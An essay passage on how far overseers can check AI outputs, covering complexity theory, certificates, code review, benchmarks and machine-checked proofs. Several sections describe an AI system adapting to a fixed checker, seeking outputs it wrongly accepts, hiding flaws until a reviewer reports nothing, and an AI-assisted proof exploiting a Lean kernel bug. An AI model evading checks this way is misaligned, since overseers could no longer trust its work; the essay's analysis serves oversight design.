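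Engineers check chip designs and software with programs called SAT solvers, which can often settle formulas with millions of variables within hours. A typical solver guesses a value for one variable, follows the consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. This works well on formulas from engineered systems, but a formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. The claim that 31 pigeons can each have one of 30 holes to themselves is obviously false, and its formula has only 930 variables. Yet Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of proof these solvers construct grows exponentially on such formulas, so solvers without special rules for counting get stuck.

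Engineers find SAT easier than its NP-completeness suggested. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) provides an opposite case, where a theoretical breakthrough made nothing easier in practice. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3SAT formula with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would allow an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and researchers had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, which is still exponential.

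In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new algorithms take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any ε > 0 it eventually falls below εn.

The proved bounds beat the best older methods only on extremely large formulas. Majdoddin (2026) calculated where this advantage begins in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The most favourable 3SAT case was counting the settings that satisfy a formula with as many clauses as variables. Even with Majdoddin's improvements to Anthropic's algorithm, the advantage there begins at about 2^420 clauses, or roughly 10^126, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. For 3SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables,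 and OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger formulas.

Better constants won't fix this. Majdoddin proved, using a simplified measure of computational work, that no algorithm with the same grid design can gain on general 3SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so a practical version would need a different kind of construction.

The refutation removed the basis for hundreds of hardness results that had assumed ETH. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It holds that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT formulas of length L, written as lists of clauses, in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time. The October algorithms don't contradict this, because they reduce the exponent by less than any fixed power. Brunner and colleagues also proved that the Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to the recently proposed Weak ETH, which makes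 the same kind of claim about 3SAT in terms of the number of variables.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis recovers most of the lost results in a slightly weaker form. For 3SAT formulas whose structure can be drawn without crossing lines, ETH ruled out algorithms taking 2^o(√n) steps, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) for every ε > 0. It can't recover results that depend on logarithmic factors. For one problem about finding groups in a k-by-k grid, ETH ruled out 2^o(k log k), but the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only 2^O(k^(1−ε)).

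The new methods also apply beyond SAT. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, proved that if checking a certificate takes t steps, an algorithm can decide in 2^O(t/√log t) steps whether an acceptable certificate exists. For large enough t, this is faster than trying every certificate. It is still slower than the 2^O(n/log n) bound in Hirahara's theorem, so it doesn't undermine the hardness assumption there.

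In an interview published in The Standard (2026), Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. He saw no current threat to security, though future extensions might require stronger encryption. For an overseer, finding answers to problems of any practical size is about as hard as it was before October.

### Finding the inputs that defeat a checker

The sources of cases considered so far don't react to the checker. An AI system under oversight might, by searching for outputs that the checker will wrongly accept. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) proves that this kind of search can be easy. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for SAT makes mistakes, and the paper gives an efficient method that takes the text of any such algorithm and produces at most three formulas, at least one of which the algorithm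 gets wrong. The method works at infinitely many input lengths.

The proof uses the outputs of the algorithm, B, to find B's errors. It first builds a search procedure, S, much like the one that found {4, 5} by removing numbers from a list. S runs B on a formula and stops if B outputs "unsatisfiable". If B outputs "satisfiable", S sets the first variable to true, then to false, and runs B on both of the resulting formulas. If B outputs "unsatisfiable" for both, at least one of its three outputs is wrong, and S reports those three formulas. Otherwise S continues with a version that B labelled satisfiable and repeats this with the next variable. Once every variable has a value, S tests whether those values satisfy the original formula. S outputs "satisfiable" only if they do. If they don't, S has again found an error in B's outputs.

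The second step uses this claim: "There is a satisfiable formula of length n for which S finds no solution." If P ≠ NP, the claim is true for infinitely many n, since otherwise S would solve SAT efficiently. It is also an existential claim with a short certificate, namely the formula and a setting that satisfies it. One can therefore translate the claim into a SAT formula, F, and run S on F. There are three possible outcomes:

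1. S catches B in an error and reports at most three formulas, one of which B gets wrong.
2. S outputs "unsatisfiable". It does this only when B does, and F is satisfiable, so B is wrong about F.
3. S solves F. The solution contains a satisfiable formula, x, on which S fails. Running S on x must then either catch B in an error or end with B wrongly labelling x unsatisfiable.

Choosing at random among the formulas this method produces gives a samplable distribution on which a deterministic B errs with probability at least 1/6, again for infinitely many lengths.

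This theorem does not rule out Heuristica, where every samplable distribution has an algorithm that does well on it. In Heuristica, the algorithm can be chosen to suit the distribution, whereas the theorem starts with an algorithm and tailors a distribution to it, using a sampler that runs the algorithm. Gutfreund and colleagues use the name Super-Heuristica for a world in which a single algorithm does well on every samplable distribution, and their theorem shows that this world is impossible if P ≠ NP. A method that works on one source of hard problems is therefore not guaranteed to work on another.

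Oversight has a similar order of moves. If the overseer commits to a checker and an AI system then adapts to it, the AI system has the advantage. An overseer who can study the new outputs and revise the checker may recover, at least until the AI system adapts again.

### What this means for a human checker

The theorem requires the text of the reviewer's procedure. Nobody has that text for a human reviewer, or a proof that the procedure runs in polynomial time. Albert Atserias later found a version that only needs to query the procedure, but the procedure must be a small circuit. An AI overseer comes much closer to meeting these conditions, because its code exists and its running time has a limit. So does an AI model trained to predict what a human reviewer will accept.

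The theorem also guarantees mistakes only at infinitely many input lengths, which need not include the length of the file under review. It doesn't identify which of the three formulas the algorithm gets wrong, either. Gutfreund and colleagues discuss a stronger tool suggested by Adam Smith, a "dream-breaker", which would output a satisfiable formula and a solution that the algorithm had missed. One-way functions would make this possible, since a tester could set problems with known answers, as Grouse does in Minicrypt. Building a dream-breaker from worst-case hardness alone was an open problem in 2007.

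The theorem's most important limit is that it concerns a checker working without certificates. A verifier that receives both a formula and a proposed solution only has to test the solution, so it makes no mistakes for an adversary to find. Even the procedure S, which has to search for solutions, can miss a satisfiable formula but never accepts an unsatisfiable one. If an overseer insists on certificates for existential claims, an adversary may cause them to lose some good work, but they won't accept a false claim.

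The same kind of failure is dangerous with universal claims. Suppose a formula encodes "some input of at most 1,000 characters makes this program delete a file". If the checker wrongly outputs "unsatisfiable", the overseer concludes that the program is safe. An adversary would look for a harmful program whose formula causes this error. Many SAT solvers guard against it by producing a proof of unsatisfiability that a simpler program can check. A hard formula may then cause a delay or an unmanageably long proof, but a sound proof checker won't accept a wrong answer.

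### What selection does to a 1% error rate

A checker can also fail badly without an adversary when correct answers are rare. Suppose an AI system generates candidate solutions to a hard problem and 1 in 1,000 is correct. The checker accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts the correct one and, on average, about 10 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct.

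In general, if a share p of the candidates is correct and the checker accepts a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is:

*p / (p + (1 − p)f).*

| Correct candidates | Wrong candidates accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any share above zero | 0% | 100% |

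A 1% error rate gives excellent results when half the candidates are correct but poor results when correct ones are rare. Correct candidates are likely to be rare on the hard tasks that people most want to delegate.

If the AI system generates candidates until one passes, it needs about 91 attempts on average. An overseer who receives only the last candidate sees a single answer that passed a test with a 1% error rate, and may not know about the failed attempts. It therefore helps to know how many candidates the system tried and how often such candidates are correct.

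A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two independent checks that each accept 1% of wrong answers would together accept 0.01%, which raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 9% to 91%. But wrong answers that fool one reviewer often fool another for the same reason. If the second check accepts half of the wrong answers that passed the first, the share rises only to about 17%.

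The 1% is an average over some collection of wrong answers, usually the ones used to test the checker. An AI system may make different mistakes, especially if its training rewarded it for pleasing a judge. If the checker accepts half of that system's wrong answers, only about 0.2% of the accepted answers are correct. With a sound verifier, f is zero for every source of answers, so an accepted answer is just as reliable even if the system tries a million candidates.

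## Which parts of code review have certificates?

To change a shared codebase, a programmer usually submits a set of proposed edits called a pull request. A maintainer, someone responsible for the codebase, then merges the edits or asks for changes. A maintainer who merges the edits accepts that they do what somebody asked for, break nothing that worked before, hide nothing malicious and won't make the code harder to work on. One failing input is enough to reject the edits, but accepting them requires other evidence.

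### One failing input proves a bug

For about nine years, Java's standard library had a bug in its binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where the item could be. The code found the middle of the range by adding the two endpoints and dividing by two. Ordinary whole numbers in Java can't exceed 2,147,483,647. With endpoints of 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion, the sum passes that limit and wraps round to a negative number, so the program crashes when it tries to read item number −897,483,648.

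A list long enough to crash the search is a certificate for the claim "this code has a bug". The reviewer can run the search on the list and see the crash without finding the faulty line or trusting whoever supplied the list.

Other bugs are harder to prove. A crash is plainly wrong, but a wrong answer proves a bug only if someone has stated what the right answer is. Some failures appear only when two parts of a program run in a particular order, so the evidence has to record the order as well as the input. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepted that proving a bug may take a complicated test case, and that people may then need a second AI assistant to look for mistakes in it.

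AI systems now find failing inputs in bulk, a job that used to take scarce experts. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source programs for planted vulnerabilities. To get credit for a vulnerability, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. Each task cost about $152 on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models then helped uncover 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, some up to 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

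Such searches provide much less evidence about the bugs that remain. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who found that each round of scanning with Claude models left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. A security firm also reported that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model it tested. Fixing everything those other models reported would have left these bugs in the code.

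### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no program can check the universal claims perfectly. It applies to every property that depends on what a program does rather than how its text looks, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

The proof shows that if a checker could always determine whether a program ever deletes a file, it could also be used to solve the halting problem. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that simulates P on x, without letting the simulated P touch any real files, and then deletes a file. Q deletes a file exactly when P stops on x. The checker's result for Q would therefore show whether P stops on x, which no program can determine in every case.

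The theorem concerns a single algorithm that must handle every program, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, a one-line program that prints a word never deletes a file, and this is easy to prove. Whoever writes a long program may also know why it is safe and be able to write the reason down as a proof that others can check. The theorem also doesn't apply if the program's input length and running time are limited, though checking every case may then take too much computation.

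A general checker can also be useful if people let it reject some safe programs. The compiler for the Rust programming language rejects any ordinary code that it can't verify is free of certain memory errors, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite code that has no such errors. An overseer can also make the bad behaviour impossible. If a program runs without permission to delete files, the overseer doesn't need a proof that it never tries to, but does rely on the system that enforces the permission.

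A checker can certify that a file complies with a policy even if nobody can prove that the file is highly complex. For example, if the policy is that a file must end in a zero, anyone can check the last digit of a long, random-looking file. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify all the cases that comply with a policy once they are complex enough, where a case's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This conclusion is stronger than the paper's theorem supports. The theorem shows that the combined claim "this case complies *and* its complexity is above n" is unprovable for large n, but Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that the second half is unprovable on its own. Hasan's practical advice, that each output should come with its own proof for a checker to test, doesn't depend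 on the stronger conclusion.

### What passing a test proves

A passing test proves that the program gave the expected result for one input in one environment. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and covering them at a billion tests a second would take 585 years, so testers try a small sample. Java's binary search passed its tests for years despite a bug, because the bug appeared only on lists of more than a billion items, and hardly anyone tests a search on lists that long.

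A sample can still support a statistical claim. Suppose a program fails on 1 in 1,000 of its users' inputs. If testers draw 3,000 of those inputs at random, the chance that all of them pass is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 3,000 pass, the testers have good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for inputs of that kind. They have almost no evidence about whether the program has a hidden function that only one secret 64-bit code triggers, because random tests would almost never include that code. Short tests also miss failures that develop only after weeks of running.

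A reviewer who reads the program may notice the line that compares the input with the secret code. Reading helps less with a learned model, which consists of billions of numbers. In 2022, cryptographers proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant flaws in such models that no efficient test can find.

### Proofs that travel with the code

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a certificate for universal claims about programs, which they called proof-carrying code. It lets a computer run a program from an untrusted source:

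1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as "the program reads only its own memory".
2. The author sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer works out, from the program itself, a logical statement that must be true if the program is to obey the policy.
4. A small proof checker goes through the proof and accepts the program only if the proof establishes that statement.

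Because of the third step, an author can't attach a valid proof about some other, harmless program. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. Necula and Lee tried the method on programs that sort network traffic. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and only had to be checked once. The programs then ran without further safety checks.

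The proof covers every input, which no set of tests can do for a program with many possible inputs. The recipient has to trust the hardware, the proof checker, and the software that derives the statement, but not the author.

For decades, few programs came with such proofs because the proofs took so much work to write. The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, spent about 20 person-years writing roughly 200,000 lines of proof. AI systems are now taking over this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those figures are probably well out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports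 that the company's new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

In the vericoding benchmark, the models received the specification. In ordinary work someone has to write it, and a mistake in it can make a valid proof worthless. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. It is then complete, and still shorter than most sorting programs. For an online shop or a text editor, writing a full specification may take as much work as writing the program, and the result may still omit much of what users want.

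AI systems can draft specifications too, but then people have to check them. In the 2025 benchmark VERINA, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half of the tasks, even though these were small textbook-style problems.

The assumptions behind a proof can also fail. In his book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct using the same midpoint calculation that later failed in Java. The proof holds for whole numbers of unlimited size, which real computers don't have.

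Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The proofs relied on assumptions about the surrounding software, and most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The researchers then built a tool to test those boundaries, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

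AI-written verified code has the same weak point. In early 2026 an AI agent rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A researcher then fed it millions of generated inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime and a crash in a file parser that nobody had verified. The proof greatly reduced the amount of code that could contain such errors, but people still had to test the rest.

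### Code that passes the tests but isn't acceptable

Most projects have tests but no formal proofs, so it matters how often code that passes the tests is good enough to merge. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all the tests written by the human author in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

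Four of those 15 submissions passed all the tests. One of the four still got the core function wrong, all four had too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing submission would take an average of 26 minutes. The original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the sample was very small.

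In the larger comparison in METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. They didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. This shows that maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 68%.

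After that adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or project conventions, but in others the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Human contributors can usually respond to feedback, but the agents had no chance to. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so newer models may do better. The finding that tests leave out much of what maintainers care about is less likely to have changed, because it concerns the tests rather than the models.

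Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name was not in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault, but the tests checked fixes for three.

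METR had found little sign of this. Only 1 of 27 problems had a valid solution among the rejected ones. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to be the cause. Its figure of 59.4% of those problems comes to about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original human solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning for one of them it recalled a required parameter from the project's published release notes. The code passed, but that was weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem. OpenAI later found similar flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. It explained that developers write the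 tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

### Writing down what maintainers want

The coding company Cognition tried to put more of the maintainers' standards into its benchmark FrontierCode. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser signs of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score.

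Some of the criteria check things that ordinary tests leave out. For example, the agent has to write its own tests, and the grader runs them on the original, unrepaired code. If they pass there, they don't detect the problem. Each task's author also checks the criteria for soundness by trying to get a bad solution past them, as a lazy or hostile programmer might. The author then checks for completeness by writing a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

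One task shows why better tests can't close the whole gap. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The maintainer's preferred version shows the user the same text, so no test of the program's output can distinguish the two. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines will go to the wrong place, and the maintainer made this a blocker.

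FrontierCode leaves such judgements partly to a language model, which grades the code against written instructions. This grading covers more than a set of tests would, but the model can make mistakes.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks with 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug that also exists in related code, the agent should find and fix both instances. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, and Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. According to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%.

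A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the solutions cleared every blocker, because failures count as zero and no solution can score more than 100%. The true share is probably higher, so the score does not measure the share that maintainers would merge. Maintainers' approval is also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project had merged, and one of Cognition's automated audits found a security vulnerability in merged code.

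### How many bugs do reviewers catch?

People miss many bugs when they read code. In a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, 30 hired developers reviewed a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. They found 2.33 on average, and nobody found all seven.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early attempt by OpenAI to help people review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that exposed them. It caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, while paid human reviewers caught about 25%, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

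False alarms became a serious problem once anyone could generate bug reports. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 the code around a known Linux vulnerability and asked it 100 times to look for flaws. It found the vulnerability in 8 runs and reported nonexistent ones in 28. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, estimated in mid-2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports were genuine. They ended their reward scheme in January 2026 because they were receiving so many worthless AI-written reports.

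A project can avoid much of this work by accepting only bug reports that include an input that triggers the bug. A computer can then run the program on that input and discard the report if nothing goes wrong. The project will miss some real bugs that are hard to reproduce, but its maintainers won't spend days investigating bugs that don't exist.

Tools that review everyday code usually don't supply such inputs, so their makers try to limit false alarms in other ways. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it had tuned its Codex reviewer to raise fewer false alarms even if it missed more bugs, since programmers ignore a tool that is often wrong. OpenAI's own engineers changed their code after about half of the reviewer's comments. This tradeoff is sensible for a tool that helps people find bugs, but poor if an overseer treats the absence of comments as approval.

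More recent models miss fewer bugs. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic, so it missed about 190. The rate may be lower for unknown flaws, because the model could have read about some of the published ones in training. Help Net Security's report doesn't include a false alarm rate.

Even so, a review with that detection rate would be valuable against honest mistakes. Suppose 5% of changes contain a vulnerability, and the reviewer catches 89.6% of those and raises no false alarms. A change that passes then has about a 0.5% chance of containing a vulnerability. The calculation doesn't apply to an AI system that keeps trying ways to hide a flaw until the reviewer reports nothing.

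### Testing the claims against the five conditions

The claims that make up a code review do very differently on the five conditions.

| Claim | Stated criterion | Short evidence in time | Cheap check | Sound against selected answers | Covers what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This input makes the program fail | Yes, for crashes and stated results | Yes, the input | Usually, by running it | Yes, in a trustworthy test environment | Enough to send the code back |
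| The program passes these tests | Yes | Yes, the results | Usually | Only for the inputs tested | No |
| The program meets this specification on every input | Yes | Only with a proof | Usually | Yes, if the checker and its assumptions are correct | Only what the specification includes |
| The program contains nothing malicious | Only in part | Not in general | No | No | Yes, for security |
| A maintainer should merge this | Only in part | Partly, the code and its tests | Cheaper than writing it, but takes expert time | No | Closest to yes |

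Bug reports with a failing input come closest to the NP model. They give an overseer a sound reason to reject code. Formal proofs can give a sound reason to accept it, and the labour of writing them was the main obstacle, which AI systems are removing. The fifth condition then becomes the difficult one, since someone still has to decide what the specification should include.

"Nothing malicious" fails the first condition as well as the second, because nobody has a precise definition of malice that fits every program. An overseer can replace part of the claim with narrower claims, such as "this program never opens a network connection" or "this program never reads the password file". These are precise enough to prove or to enforce with permissions. But a program could still do harm without the network or the password file, for instance by giving slightly wrong answers to a calculation that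 people rely on. To rule that out, the overseer would need a specification of the right answers.

The decision to merge fails on soundness. Maintainers disagree with one another's past decisions about a third of the time, and an AI system that has learned what they tend to approve can aim for their approval. Cognition's blockers turn some of that judgement into checks that a computer can run, but an experienced developer spent more than 40 hours per task writing them. That is reasonable for a benchmark that will grade many models, but not for a single change that someone can write by hand in an hour or two.

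## Which research results can be checked more cheaply than they were produced?

A research result may be a formula, a proof, a measurement or an argument. Checking it can take from a few minutes of arithmetic to years in a laboratory. How long this takes depends more on the evidence that comes with the result than on how hard the result was to find.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map in three dimensions turns three numbers into three others by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near a given point. If the determinant isn't zero there, inputs close enough to that point all have different outputs, so the map is reversible nearby. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was that in any number of dimensions, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere is reversible everywhere.

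In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample, which the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find. Terence Tao wrote it out a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. With u = 1 + xy, the map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- *u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)*
- *y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*
- *2x − 3x²y − x³z*

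To confirm the counterexample, a checker differentiates each formula with respect to x, y and z and computes the determinant of the nine derivatives, which simplifies to the constant −2. The checker must also confirm that two inputs share an output. Tao gives three that do: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2, so the first output coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

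A computer algebra program does all of this in a moment. Someone without one could instead test the determinant, a polynomial of degree at most 18, at random points. If it weren't −2 everywhere, the chance of getting −2 at a point with coordinates drawn at random from a million values would be at most 18 in a million.

Finding the map was much harder. About 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while a map of this degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force could have found the map. The check is so easy that Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz repeated it in a separate proof-checking program, Isabelle, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

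This arithmetic does not explain why the map works. Tao spent most of his post on that question and traced the map to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, any of which can be the linear polynomial, so three inputs give the same output. One step of the construction was still a coincidence that he could verify but not fully explain. The conjecture was a universal claim, so a single example refuted it for three or more dimensions. It is still open in two dimensions.

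### The NIST seeds

Much of the web uses elliptic curves, a type of equation, for digital signatures. In 2000, the US standards institute NIST published five widely used curves, each with a seed supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that hashing the seed gives some of the curve's parameters, so anyone could confirm that a curve came from its seed. But this didn't address the worry that the NSA had tried many seeds until one gave a curve it knew how to break, because nobody outside the agency knew where the seeds came from.

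In October 2026 an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find the source of the published seeds for elliptic curves such as P-256. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), it compared 34 combinations of 1990s random number generators with the seeds. Some seeds had zeros exactly where lrand48, a generator in the standard C library, would leave them. The model reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting value, which was a clock reading. For P-256, the reading was from 16 August 1997, and the seed was candidate number 1,842.

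A checker can verify this without repeating the search by starting lrand48 with the stated clock reading, generating the 1,842nd candidate and comparing it with the published seed. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that all 160 bits match. The generator accepts about 4 billion starting values, so 10,000 candidates for each would give about 4 × 10¹³ outputs. Since there are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, a chance match is practically impossible. ynet's *תעלומה בת 25 שנה נפתרה בחצי שעה* reports that Valsorda, who had organised a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result himself.

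The match proves how the NSA generated the seed. It makes a backdoor much less plausible but doesn't rule one out, since an insider could in principle have tried millions of clock readings until one led to a weak curve. Accounts differ on whether the NSA skipped earlier candidates that would have worked, though anyone can now generate and test those candidates. The seed of another curve, B-163, is still unexplained.

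### How a proof checker works

Most theorems have no certificate that a person can check in an afternoon. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then organised a project to have a computer check every step, which took from 2003 to 2014.

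Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, in a form that a computer could check at once. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is 1/2. One zero anywhere else would refute it, so a proof has to rule out infinitely many possibilities. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

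In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. To prove that the sum of two even numbers m and n is even, the program receives whole numbers j and k, with evidence that m = 2j and n = 2k. It returns j + k, with evidence that m + n = 2(j + k). The theorem's statement describes what the program must receive and return, and checking the proof means checking that the program fits this description. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* calls this link between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

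Lean checks proofs in two stages. A large component, the elaborator, translates what people or AI systems write, including shortcuts and calls for automatic searches, into a simple formal language. A small component, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step. A correct kernel rejects a false proof even if the elaborator made a mistake, so the reliability of the check depends on a small amount of code.

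*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, warned that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. Xataka lists the four questions that its author, Kevin Buzzard, proposed:

1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favour within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard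 axioms.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked on the problem for about six weeks, and that one independent kernel checked the result in 28 minutes and another in just over three. Compiling the files took additional computing time, but nobody had to understand the proof to check it.

The fourth question is there because AI systems do find such flaws. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's official kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check. A week-old version of an independent kernel, nanoda, accepted the same proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report. Two kernels with separate bugs would very rarely accept the same accidental error, but this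 proof triggered both bugs. An overseer who relies on several checkers therefore has to keep all of them up to date.

### What people still have to read

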